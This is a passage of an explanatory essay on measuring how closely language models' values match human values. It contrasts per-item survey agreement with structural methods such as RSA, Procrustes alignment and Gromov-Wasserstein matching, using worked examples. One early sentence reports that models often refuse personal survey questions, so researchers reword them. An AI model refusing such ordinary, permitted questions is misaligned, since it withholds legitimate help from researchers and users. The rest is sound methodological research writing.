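# Comparing the structure of human and AI values, not only the answers

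## What per-item agreement measures and what it leaves out

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, give personal advice, explain political disputes and sometimes fill in opinion surveys in place of people, so it matters in practice how closely their answers follow human values. Most researchers study this with questionnaires written for people. They compare the model's answer to each question with the human answers, then average the results. A smaller body of work studies how values relate to each other, testing whether values that go together or conflict in people do the same in the model. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

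### How a model takes a survey

Each question or statement in a survey is an item, and the answer is usually a number on a scale. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) asks models how important family is in human life, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not important at all), and tells them to reply with only the number. It uses "human life" instead of "your life" because models often refuse personal questions.

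A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so it has no single fixed answer. A researcher can take the most likely answer, record the probability of each option, or sample many answers and treat them as if they came from a group of people. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, sampled 500 answers to each of 193 items. In some runs they added a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person or member of a group, such as a German or a conservative. Other researchers name a country in the prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) asks four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 101 questions in 13 pairings of language and country, and checks whether the country prompt moves the answers toward those of real residents.

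The human side of the comparison may be one person's answer, a national average or a marginal distribution, which means the shares of a population giving each answer to one item. Five measures cover most of the literature:

- Accuracy, in the strict form that *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) adopts, counts how often the model picks exactly the option the person picked.
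- Mean squared difference rescales answers to run from 0 to 1, squares the gap between model and human average on each item, and averages the squares.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poor a forecast one set of answer shares would make of another, treating the options as unordered labels.
- Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.
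- Wasserstein distance also counts how far along the scale those answers would have to move.

Suppose 50% of people choose the first of four ordered options, 30% the second, 15% the third and 5% the fourth, and the model swaps the first two shares. Total variation is then 0.20. Wasserstein distance, divided by the length of the scale, is about 0.07, because the misplaced answers are only one step off. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.10, and the squared gap between the averages, with the scale's length set to 1, is 0.004. A test that checked only the most common answer would count the item as a miss.

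So the choice of measure matters even for per-item agreement. Comparing averages can miss large differences. On a ten-point scale, a country split evenly between 1 and 10 has the same mean as one split evenly between 5 and 6. Measures that compare whole distributions detect that difference. But all five measures compare one item at a time, so averaging their results across items still measures only per-item agreement.

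Even accuracy, which can compare each simulated answer with a real person's, guarantees that the relations between answers are right only if the model matches every respondent on every item. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to each of two items. A model that answers yes for everyone scores 60% on both, but its simulated people all give the same answers.

### The World Values Survey and the circle of values

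Many of these studies take their human answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey that teams of researchers repeat in waves. In a call for new investigators, the World Values Survey (2025) reports data from over 120 countries across more than 40 years, on subjects that include family, religion, gender, tolerance, political trust, migration and happiness. Its seventh wave has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a data page from the German social-science archive GESIS. An eighth wave began in January 2024, but recent studies of models still use the seventh, so they compare 2026 models with opinions that people mostly gave between 2017 and 2022. The survey grew out of a European project, and Williams and colleagues caution that Western assumptions shape both its questions and how researchers interpret the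 answers.

The WVS does not supply a theory of how values relate to one another. Many structural studies use the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed ten basic values that people in all societies are likely to recognise and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, so one act can often serve both, while values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Schwartz (2022) points out that people do pursue conflicting values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

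The table's rows follow the order of the circle, so the last row and the first are neighbours on it. The aims condense the definitions in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012).

| Value | Aim | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
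| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious custom | Conservation |
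| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Two oppositions organise the circle. Openness to change is opposite conservation, which here means order, self-restraint and keeping things as they are. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own interests and of success relative to others, is opposite self-transcendence, which is concern for the interests of others. Tradition and conformity share a wedge, with tradition on the outside because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side.

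The division into ten values is convenient rather than natural. Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle of values to the continuum of colours, which can be divided in many places, and their 2012 paper divides the circle into 19 values. They looked for the finer divisions partly on maps of survey answers from 344 samples in 83 countries, which place items close together when people's answers to them correlate. The circle is therefore a claim about correlations, for example that someone who rates tradition unusually high will tend to rate stimulation low.

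How people rank the values is separate from how the values relate to each other. Individuals rank them quite differently, but Schwartz reports in *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) that the average rankings of most societal groups are similar. Matching national averages is therefore limited evidence that a model's values are structured like people's. One generic ranking would come fairly close to the averages of many countries, even if the model's values were not related in anything like the circle.

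### Two questions, three populations

Three imaginary towns have 100 people each. In every town, 50 people support policy A and 50 support policy B.

| | Support both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Second town | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Third town | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In the first town the two policies have the same supporters (correlation +1), in the second nobody supports both (−1), and in the third a person's view of A doesn't predict their view of B (0). The marginal distributions are identical, so a model that answered yes to each question half the time would get a perfect distributional score for all three towns.

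When half the population supports each policy and a share *a* supports both, the correlation is 4*a* − 1, and *a* can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 without changing the support for either policy. When 90% support each policy, at least 80% must support both, so the individual support rates largely determine the joint distribution. Per-item agreement therefore leaves out the most on divisive items, which are often the ones researchers most want a value survey to capture.

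*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) shows how this can affect an analysis. Suppose two yes-or-no traits always coincide in the human population, but a model generates them independently, each with probability one half. An analyst predicting one trait from the other would find a slope of 1 in the human data and 0 in the model's data. A model can also get the overall share exactly right while missing a difference between groups, as when 30% of one group and 70% of an equally large second group say yes, but the model gives 50% for both.

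Per-item scores that compare marginal distributions ignore how answers to different items are related. Suppose a survey file has one row per respondent and one column per item, and each column is shuffled separately. Every item keeps its marginal distribution, so none of these scores change. But the rows no longer describe real respondents, and any remaining correlations between items are due to chance. Libovický uses 143 items, which form 10,153 pairs, and these scores don't measure the correlation in any of them.

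Some ways of running the survey have much the same effect as shuffling the answers. If a researcher puts each item to the model in a fresh conversation, nothing links one answer to the next, and simulated people who share a persona prompt get their answers at random from a common pool. Asking all the items in one conversation, as Libovický does, can link the answers, but few studies have checked whether it does. Of the 27 empirical reports that Hou and Wang review, 23 compare marginal distributions and 5 compare joint structure, with some reports counted in both groups.

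### Which human structure is worth matching

Whether a model should reproduce every human correlation depends on what it is used for. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) argues this for simulated surveys. Filling in a missing answer requires accuracy about individuals, studying how widely opinions vary requires the right distribution, and studying group differences requires the right relations. A sample can pass one of these checks and fail another. The argument also applies to a model's values more broadly, which have at least three uses that need separating.

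One use of a model is to stand in for a population. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) describes how researchers have a model answer as many different people and treat the results as a poll, to estimate opinion, reach groups that are hard to recruit or pilot a questionnaire. For this use, the model should reproduce the correlations between people's answers, whether or not they make sense. For example, if voters who want stricter gun laws also tend to want higher taxes, a simulated electorate without that partisan link will miscount the voters who support a platform combining the two, even if no principle connects guns to taxes. Someone who needs only the support for a single measure doesn't need these correlations. Someone who needs realistic individuals may need more than correlations, since Kumagae and Kaneko note that a simulated population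 can match people on pairs of questions and still contain combinations of answers that no real respondent gave.

By contrast, an assistant with priorities of its own represents no electorate, and it would be a defect if its positions grouped along party lines. An assistant that inferred a user's views on tax from a remark about guns would be stereotyping. If its own stances on the two issues shifted together between conversations, it would be acting like a partisan who keeps changing sides.

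Other parts of human structure may still be worth having in an assistant. A person planning a retirement that is both safe and thrilling will run into the tension between security and stimulation, whatever their politics, and advice that ignores it is bad advice. Here it matters how the assistant ranks values when it cannot satisfy them all. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies such rankings by having people and models sort the same 140 moral statements into a fixed number of places, so that one statement can rise only if another falls. It treats the human result as a reference for its own instrument and sample, not as universal morality. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) instead compares models with WVS respondents in a space with one dimension for each of Schwartz's ten values.

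Correlations are hard to interpret for a single assistant. They require variation, and an assistant's answers vary only from run to run, while a population's vary from person to person. Libovický treats each conversation as comparable to one respondent, which is reasonable for a simulated crowd, but for one assistant the variation may be little more than noise. Libovický also points out that surveys assume people's answers reflect how they act, and that nothing guarantees this for a model. This caveat applies equally to per-item scores.

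The remaining use is to test whether a model understands how human values relate, which it may do without holding any of them. A mediator or an adviser needs this understanding. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) prompts models to hold particular values, gives them a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, and checks whether the correlations between values resemble the human ones. For this purpose, matching people is correct, even where their opinions cluster along partisan lines. The correct answer also depends on the society, since opinions that go together in one may not in another. A high score suggests that the model has this understanding, but it is weak evidence of what the model would put first when its own choices are at stake.

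Structural scores, which measure how well two such sets of relations match, can also mislead. If every respondent's ratings rose by two points on a scale with room at the top, the correlations would stay the same but every average would be wrong. A model could in principle have the human pattern of relations and still recommend things that hardly anyone wants. Anyone who tests a model's values therefore needs to know when per-item and structural scores disagree, and which to believe when they do.

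## How two structures are compared: the methods and a worked example

Suppose people rate the importance of four things on a scale from 0 to 10, and their average scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Three models then rate the same four things.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | |
| Model A | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
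| Model C | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The mean absolute error compares scores item by item and averages the gaps between the model's scores and the human ones. It is the same for Models A and B, although Model A keeps the human order and spacing and only scores every item two points too high, while Model B swaps the first two items and the last two. Model C has the largest error and reverses the human priorities. Every structural method ignores some of the information in these scores, and the methods give different results for the three models because they ignore different information.

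### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, and Zheng and colleagues credit it to a 2008 paper by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues. A brain scan and a computer model share no units, so a researcher can't subtract one from the other, but can measure how differently the brain responds to each pair of images, do the same for the model, and compare the two sets of differences. Each set forms a distance matrix, which Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe as showing which distinctions the brain or model emphasises and which it plays down.

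With survey answers the procedure has four steps:

1. Describe each item by a list of numbers, such as its ratings on several questions. Write xᵢₖ for the rating of item i on question k.
2. Compute the distance between every two items, usually the Euclidean distance Dᵢⱼ = √(Σₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²).
3. Do the same with the model's ratings to get a second matrix, D′.
4. Keep each pair once, since the matrices are symmetric, and correlate the human distances with the model's. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

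In the four-item example, each item has only one score, so the distance between two items is the absolute difference between their scores.

| Pair of items | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Model C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The correlation with the human distances is 1 for Model A and −0.2 for Model B, so RSA distinguishes two models that the mean absolute error could not. The correlation is also 1 for Model C, which is a serious problem.

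Model B's negative score means that some items far apart for people are close together for the model, and vice versa. Model B puts items 1 and 4, the human extremes, only two points apart, and items 2 and 3 six points apart. But it still scores items 3 and 4 above items 1 and 2, and its scores correlate 0.6 with the human scores, so the negative score doesn't mean that Model B has reversed the human priorities.

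These figures use the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which is highest when the model's distances rise in a straight line with the human ones. Many researchers instead use Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks of the distances. It is highest when pairs that are further apart for people are also further apart for the model, regardless of how much. This suits rating scales, where a step from 2 to 3 may not mean the same as a step from 8 to 9. Spearman's correlation is about −0.07 for Model B and still 1 for the other two.

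The choice of distance matters too. In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) compared the emotions that people reported while watching videos with the emotions that Google's Gemini model predicted. They used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of ratings and not on their length. Two clips with the same mix of fear and disgust therefore count as identical, even if one is much more intense. With only one positive score per item, as in the example, every angle is zero, so cosine similarity can't distinguish the items. Researchers can also ask for distances directly instead of calculating them from ratings of each item. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023)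 asked people and GPT models how different two colours are, on a scale from 0 to 7.

Structural agreement is often lower than ordinary agreement on the same data. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026), students and language models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, so each sentence became a point in 40 dimensions. GPT-4's average ratings for a type of sentence correlated with the human averages at roughly 0.60 to 0.90. Its distances between sentences correlated with the human distances at about 0.50 to 0.85 with the first of two prompts. For Llama 3.2, a small model, the distances between sarcastic sentences were unrelated to the human ones (a correlation of 0.007). Some of the difference between ordinary and structural agreement may be noise, because the ordinary correlations used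 averages over all the sentences of a type, while the comparison of distances (RSA) used single sentences.

### Deciding what to ignore

A score is invariant to a change if making that change to either set of data leaves the score the same. The four most important changes here are shifts, which add the same amount to every item; stretches, which multiply everything by the same positive number; rotations, which turn the whole arrangement of points; and reflections, which mirror it.

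None of these four changes affects an RSA score based on Euclidean distances. A shift cancels out when we subtract one item's coordinates from another's, and turning or mirroring a set of points doesn't change the distances between them. A stretch multiplies every distance by the same factor, which doesn't change the correlation. So a model that scored the four items 1, 2, 3 and 4, using only the bottom of the scale, would get the same perfect RSA score as Model A.

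Asanuma and colleagues point out that people and models may use a word like "joy" differently, which spoils a comparison of ratings clip by clip but may leave the relations between clips intact. The case for ignoring such differences is stronger inside a neural network, because the numbering of its artificial neurons is arbitrary. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) defines these invariances formally and notes that preparing the data can also make a measure invariant. For example, subtracting each column's mean (centring) makes any later measure ignore shifts.

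Researchers disagree about which differences a measure should ignore. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, review an argument that it should ignore every invertible linear change, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others, because the network's next layer could undo it. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues for a stricter standard that ignores rotations, reflections and uniform stretches but not uneven ones. The looser standard fails when each item has more coordinates than there are items, because almost any arrangement of points can then be turned into almost any other, so every model looks the same. This can easily happen in value research, where a study may compare a dozen countries using thousands of coordinates taken from inside a model.

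### Drawing maps and fitting one to another

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns a distance matrix into a picture. In one common version, a computer places a point zᵢ for each item so as to minimise

Σᵢ<ⱼ (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − Dᵢⱼ)²,

where ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ is the distance between two points on the map and Dᵢⱼ is the distance that the data call for. The human distances in the example fit perfectly on a line, with the items at 0, 2, 4 and 6. They fit just as well at 6, 4, 2 and 0, or anywhere else along the line, since distances don't fix a position or a direction. The top, bottom, left and right of an MDS map therefore mean nothing until someone interprets them.

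*Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of brain-imaging research, describes MDS as a tool for exploring data and RSA as a way to test a hypothesis about how two matrices relate. The two methods suit the same roles in value research. An MDS map can suggest that a model places tradition oddly close to stimulation, but a flat map of a structure with many dimensions has to distort some distances, so the researcher should check this in the distance matrix.

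Procrustes alignment compares two sets of points directly. It takes its name from a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed. Put the human coordinates in a matrix H, with one row per item, and the model's coordinates in a matrix M of the same shape. (If one has fewer columns, zeros can fill the gap.) After centring both, find the rotation or reflection R that minimises

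‖HR − M‖, subject to RᵀR = I.

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the condition on R rules out stretching. Peter Schönemann published the general solution in 1966. His method computes the singular value decomposition HᵀM = USVᵀ, which splits HᵀM into two rotations or reflections and a set of stretches, and sets R = UVᵀ. The mismatch is the value of ‖HR − M‖ for this R. Zheng and colleagues instead report the correlation between the entries of HR and those of M, which also removes any difference in overall scale.

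With one coordinate per item, R can only be +1 or −1, so the Procrustes score is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. Centring turns the human scores into −3, −1, 1 and 3. Model A's scores become identical to these, so the fit is perfect. Model B's become −1, −3, 3 and 1, which fit best with R = +1, and the correlation is 0.6. Model C's become 3, 1, −1 and −3, and multiplying them by −1 makes the fit perfect.

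Model B gets 0.6 from Procrustes alignment and −0.2 from RSA on the same four numbers. Both figures are correct. The Procrustes figure is higher because Model B places each item on the correct side of the average. RSA compares only the distances between items, and Model B gets the longest distance and one of the shortest badly wrong. Procrustes alignment has the advantage of giving a mismatch for each item, so a researcher can see which items are out of place. For Model B, all four are off by two points.

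### The reflection problem

Model C rates the least important thing as the most important, yet RSA and Procrustes alignment both give it a perfect score. This could happen in practice without a model having strange values. On some survey scales, such as the one for the importance of family, a low number means very important. If a model read such scales backwards throughout, its answers would be a mirror image of the ones that match its values, and the distances between them would stay exactly the same.

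Ruling out reflections would solve the problem on a single dimension, where no rotation can reverse the axis, but not on a flat map, where rotating by a half turn reverses both axes. With RSA there is nothing to rule out, because the distances don't record the direction of each difference.

Skipping the centring step happens to catch Model C. All the raw scores are positive, so multiplying them by −1 would make the fit worse. The best R is therefore +1, and the correlation is −1. But this isn't a reliable safeguard, because without centring the fit also depends on where the scale's zero lies. A scale from −5 to 5 would bring the problem back.

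The comparison allows reflections because Zheng and colleagues get their model coordinates from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Each direction could equally well point the other way, so penalising reflections would penalise models for an arbitrary choice of sign. But Klabunde and colleagues note that ignoring rotations makes no sense when the axes have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". They also warn against using such flexible measures on a network's outputs. A measure that ignores the order of the columns would treat two classifiers as equivalent even if one were certain that every picture shows a cat and the other that every picture shows a dog.

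Importance scores have a fixed axis. If people and models answer the same questions on the same scale, the comparison doesn't need to ignore reflections, and a method that ignores them discards the most important fact about the answers, which is whether each score is high or low.

### Keeping the sign

The simplest fix is to keep the sign of each gap. For items 1 and 4, the human gap is 8 − 2 = +6, Model A's is +6, Model B's is +2 and Model C's is −6. Correlating the signed gaps gives Model C a score of −1.

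But this is less of an innovation than it looks. Let x and y be the human and model scores on n items, and take all ordered pairs, so that each gap appears once as +6 and once as −6. The gaps then average zero, and

Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) = 2n Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ − 2(Σᵢ xᵢ)(Σⱼ yⱼ) = 2n² cov(x, y),

so corr(gaps) = 2n² cov(x, y) / √(2n² var(x) · 2n² var(y)) = corr(x, y).

The correlation of the signed gaps equals the correlation of the scores, so a study that reports them as two findings counts the same result twice. For Model B, both correlations are 0.6.

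Using each pair only once breaks the equality, but the result then depends on the order in which the items are listed. For Model B, the correlation of signed gaps over the six pairs is 0.29 in the questionnaire's order. Swapping items 2 and 3 in the list changes it to 0.88, even though all the answers stay the same.

Signed gaps do add information when there are several questions. By the same algebra, pooling the gaps between every two countries on every question gives the correlation of the countries' scores after subtracting each question's average. If a model rates religion too high for every country, that error drops out, and the correlation reflects only whether the model has the differences between countries right.

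Ranks are another way to get something new. Kendall's tau uses only the signs of the gaps:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

Model B matches people on which item matters more in four of the six pairs, so its tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Tau is easy to interpret because it follows directly from the share of pairs on which the model and people match. It doesn't change as long as the items stay in the same order, however much the spacing between them is distorted.

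Ranking the signed gaps between items by size keeps some information about their spacing. A model that scores the four items 1, 2, 3 and 10 puts them in the same order as people do, so tau and Spearman's correlation of the scores are both 1. But the gap between items 1 and 3 is twice the gap between items 3 and 4 for people, and less than a third of it for the model. The rank correlation of the signed gaps, over all ordered pairs, therefore drops to 0.95.

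| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of unsigned distances (RSA) | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Rank correlation of unsigned distances | 1 | −0.07 | 1 |
| Procrustes correlation after centring | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Correlation of signed gaps, or of the scores | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Rank correlation of signed gaps | 1 | 0.64 | −1 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.33 | −1 |

None of these scores registers Model A's uniform error of two points.

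### Comparing correlation matrices

A single score per item can't show whether people who value tradition tend to dislike novelty. That requires answers from many respondents or groups, and the structure to compare is then the matrix of correlations between items. Williams and colleagues average each group's answers to each item, then correlate every pair of items across the ten groups. They do this separately for the human and simulated answers, list the entries above the diagonal of each matrix as u and u′, and compare the two lists in two ways.

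The Pearson correlation between u and u′ measures the pattern, meaning whether the pairs of items most closely linked in people are also the most closely linked in the model. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the size of the discrepancies:

RMSE = √((1/N) Σ (u − u′)²), where N is the number of pairs.

A small case with three items shows why both are necessary.

| | Items 1 and 2 | Items 1 and 3 | Items 2 and 3 | Pearson | RMSE |
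|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | | |
| Model with weak links | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Model with inflated links | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 |

Both models match the human pattern perfectly by Pearson correlation. In the model with inflated links, however, items 2 and 3 go together slightly, whereas in people they conflict. The Pearson correlation misses this difference because adding the same amount to every entry in the matrix doesn't change it, even though zero has a specific meaning there, that two items are unrelated. The RMSE detects the change, but it can make a model with no structure look good. A model whose answers were all unrelated would have an RMSE of 0.38 here, and a much lower one on a survey where the human correlations were mostly weak. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the two measures give different results on which of two ways of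 steering a model works better on individual questions.

Some researchers report the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two matrices. For n items it equals √(n(n − 1)) × RMSE, so it contains the same information as the RMSE. For the three-item models it is 0.47 and 0.73. Because the norm grows with the number of items, values from a 20-question survey and a 200-question survey are not comparable without conversion.

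Correlation matrices leave out more information than distance matrices do. RSA is unaffected by a shift or stretch that applies to all the items together, while a correlation matrix is unaffected by a separate shift and stretch for each item. A model could rate religion too high, leisure too low and family within too narrow a range without changing the correlations. The reflection problem also returns, because the correlations stay the same if every simulated respondent reverses every answer, though they change if only some of the items are reversed.

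### Matching without being told which item is which

The methods so far assume that item 1 for people corresponds to item 1 for the model, but Gromov-Wasserstein matching does not. A computer receives two distance matrices with the labels removed and searches for the pairing of items that makes the two structures agree best. The researcher then restores the labels and counts how many items the computer paired with the same item in the other matrix.

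The pairing takes the form of a table Γ, in which Γᵢₖ is the share of item i in one structure that goes to item k in the other. The computer chooses Γ to minimise

Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

If items i and j are matched to items k and l, the formula adds a penalty when the distance between i and j differs from the distance between k and l. The search for the best table can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran the search 500 times, with random starting points and different amounts of smoothing, and kept the result with the smallest total penalty. They also rescaled every matrix to run from 0 to 1, which removes differences in scale.

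In the four-item example, Model B gets a penalty of zero because it uses the same scores as people do (2, 4, 6 and 8), even though it gives them to different items. The computer pairs the human item 1 with Model B's item 2, since both have a score of 2, and pairs the rest the same way, so no item is paired with itself. A small penalty shows only that the two structures have the same shape, so the share of correct pairings is needed to show whether the same items occupy the same places.

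Gromov-Wasserstein matching can identify the correct pairing only when the structure is irregular enough for each item's position to be distinctive. Model A's four evenly spaced points look the same from either end, so the correct pairing and the fully reversed one fit equally well, and the computer may return either. Schwartz's circle could pose the same problem, since ten values spaced evenly around a circle could be paired in 20 equally good ways (ten rotations and their mirror images), only one of which is right. Real data are less regular, but failure to recover the labels could still mean that the values are arranged almost symmetrically, rather than that the model's arrangement is wrong.

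In their colour study, Kawakita and colleagues used judgements of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision, and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same colours as hexadecimal codes. For comparison, they included two standard colour systems, RGB and LAB, which use formulas to calculate the distance between colours.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation of distances | Colours paired correctly |
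|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour system | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour system | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 and LAB have similar correlations, but the computer could pair nearly every colour correctly from GPT-4's distances and almost none from LAB's (guessing would get about 1% right). So two structures can have a correlation of around 0.7 and still match only in broad outline. GPT-3.5 has a lower correlation than LAB but more correct pairings, so the two methods can also rank models differently.

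However, the share of correct pairings exaggerates differences because it counts pairing a colour with a close neighbour as a complete failure. Kawakita and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's errors were often of this kind. Colour-blind people also score under 8% in the table, though their colour perception is certainly human. A low score therefore shows only that a structure differs from the reference group's in enough detail to make the search pair colours incorrectly, not that the structure isn't human.

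Values are probably more like emotions than colours, because people's judgements about them vary more than their judgements about colours. Asanuma and colleagues used 550 video clips and reports covering 80 emotions. They compared Gemini's predictions with people's reports, and one group of people with another.

| | Gemini and people | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of ratings within a clip | 0.374 | 0.313 |
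| Correlation of distances between clips | 0.558 | 0.859 |
| Clips paired correctly | 2.4% | 16.4% |
| Clips paired within the right category | 50.5% | 66.2% |

Gemini agreed with people about individual clips slightly better than people agreed with each other. It did much worse on the distances between clips. The comparison on individual clips probably overstates how well Gemini did, because each group's rating of an emotion came from only two people, so it was noisy. But noise can't easily explain why the same two groups agreed with each other about the distances so much better than Gemini agreed with people.

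The bottom two rows show that Gemini had the broad groups roughly right and the fine distinctions wrong, which the correlation of distances alone could not have shown. The researchers sorted the clips into ten categories according to people's reports. About half the time, the computer paired a clip with one from the same category, against 17–19% for shuffled data. It might have paired a film of a puppy with a film of a kitten, but it almost never paired a clip with itself. The pattern was the same on a second set of 2,184 clips, with a correlation of 0.555, 1.7% of clips paired correctly and 54.6% paired within the right category.

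### Comparing whole populations

Wasserstein distance can also compare answers to many items at once, by treating each respondent as a point in a space with many dimensions. If both clouds of points are roughly bell-shaped, the squared distance between them has an exact formula, known as the Gaussian 2-Wasserstein distance:

W² = ‖μₘ − μₕ‖² + Tr(Σₘ + Σₕ − 2(Σₘ^½ Σₕ Σₘ^½)^½).

Here μₘ and μₕ are the average answers of the model and of people. Σₘ and Σₕ are the covariance matrices of those answers, which record how much each answer varies and how the answers vary together. Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The formula splits the distance into a difference of averages and a difference of covariances.

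*Do LLMs Have Values?* uses this distance because a model that matches the human average may still give nearly the same answer every time, or its values may vary together differently from human values.

The imaginary towns with identical support for two policies illustrate the second failure. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the town where the same people support both policies and the town where nobody supports both have equal averages, so the first term is 0. The covariance term is 1. Raising support for both policies by ten percentage points in one town would change the first term by only 0.02.

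For the four-item example, the first term is the sum of the squared errors on the items, which is 16 for Models A and B and 80 for Model C. Because this term compares only averages, it measures per-item agreement and fails to separate Models A and B for the same reason as the mean absolute error. All the structural information is in the covariance term, but that term also depends on how widely the answers vary. If a model had every correlation right but its answers had half the standard deviation of people's, the covariance term would equal a quarter of the total human variance.

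A single Wasserstein distance is therefore weak evidence about structure unless the researcher reports its two terms separately. *Do LLMs Have Values?* does this and finds that the difference of averages accounts for about 91.9% of the squared distance between models and human groups, so its headline distance only slightly reflects how the values relate to one another.

Unlike RSA, the full formula detects when only one cloud is shifted, stretched, or rotated. It also detects a reversal like Model C's through the averages, but not through the covariance term.

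### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model put the same things first? | Kendall's tau, or the correlation of the scores | The average error, since a uniform shift disappears |
| Does it treat the same things as similar? | RSA | A signed comparison, to catch reversed priorities |
| Which items are out of place in a structure with many dimensions? | Procrustes alignment, with an MDS map | Whether the data were centred, and a signed comparison |
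| Do answers go together as they do in a population? | Correlation matrices, by Pearson and RMSE | Per-item agreement on each answer |
| Is each item's position distinctive and correct? | Gromov-Wasserstein matching | The share of near misses |
| Does a simulated population have the right position and spread? | Gaussian 2-Wasserstein distance | The two terms separately |

If people and a model have scored the same items on the same scale, the ordinary correlation is the place to start. With only one score per item, RSA gives less information than the correlation does. RSA is worth using when each item has many ratings that people and models may use differently, or when the two sides have no common scale, as when a researcher compares survey answers with activity inside a model. Without a common scale, a signed comparison may be impossible, and a high RSA score could mean either that the model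 shares the human priorities or that it has them reversed.

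## What a structural score must be checked against

Suppose a model gets an RSA score of 0.2 on a survey of 20 items. The model may resemble people slightly, or it may resemble them closely but score low because the data are noisy. The score may also be due to chance, or to something other than values, such as the wording of the questions.

### Chance

Twenty items have 190 pairwise distances. If these were independent observations, a correlation of 0.2 or more would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. But each item appears in 19 of the distances, so an odd set of ratings for one item changes all 19 together. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023), Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues name this dependence as an obstacle to testing whether a result would hold for new items.

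The usual solution is the Mantel test, named after the statistician Nathan Mantel. A computer shuffles the item labels in one distance matrix, moving each row together with its column, and recalculates the correlation. Repeating this many times produces a permutation null, the range of scores to expect when the two structures have nothing to do with each other. The p-value is

p = (1 + shuffles scoring at least as high as the real data) / (1 + all shuffles).

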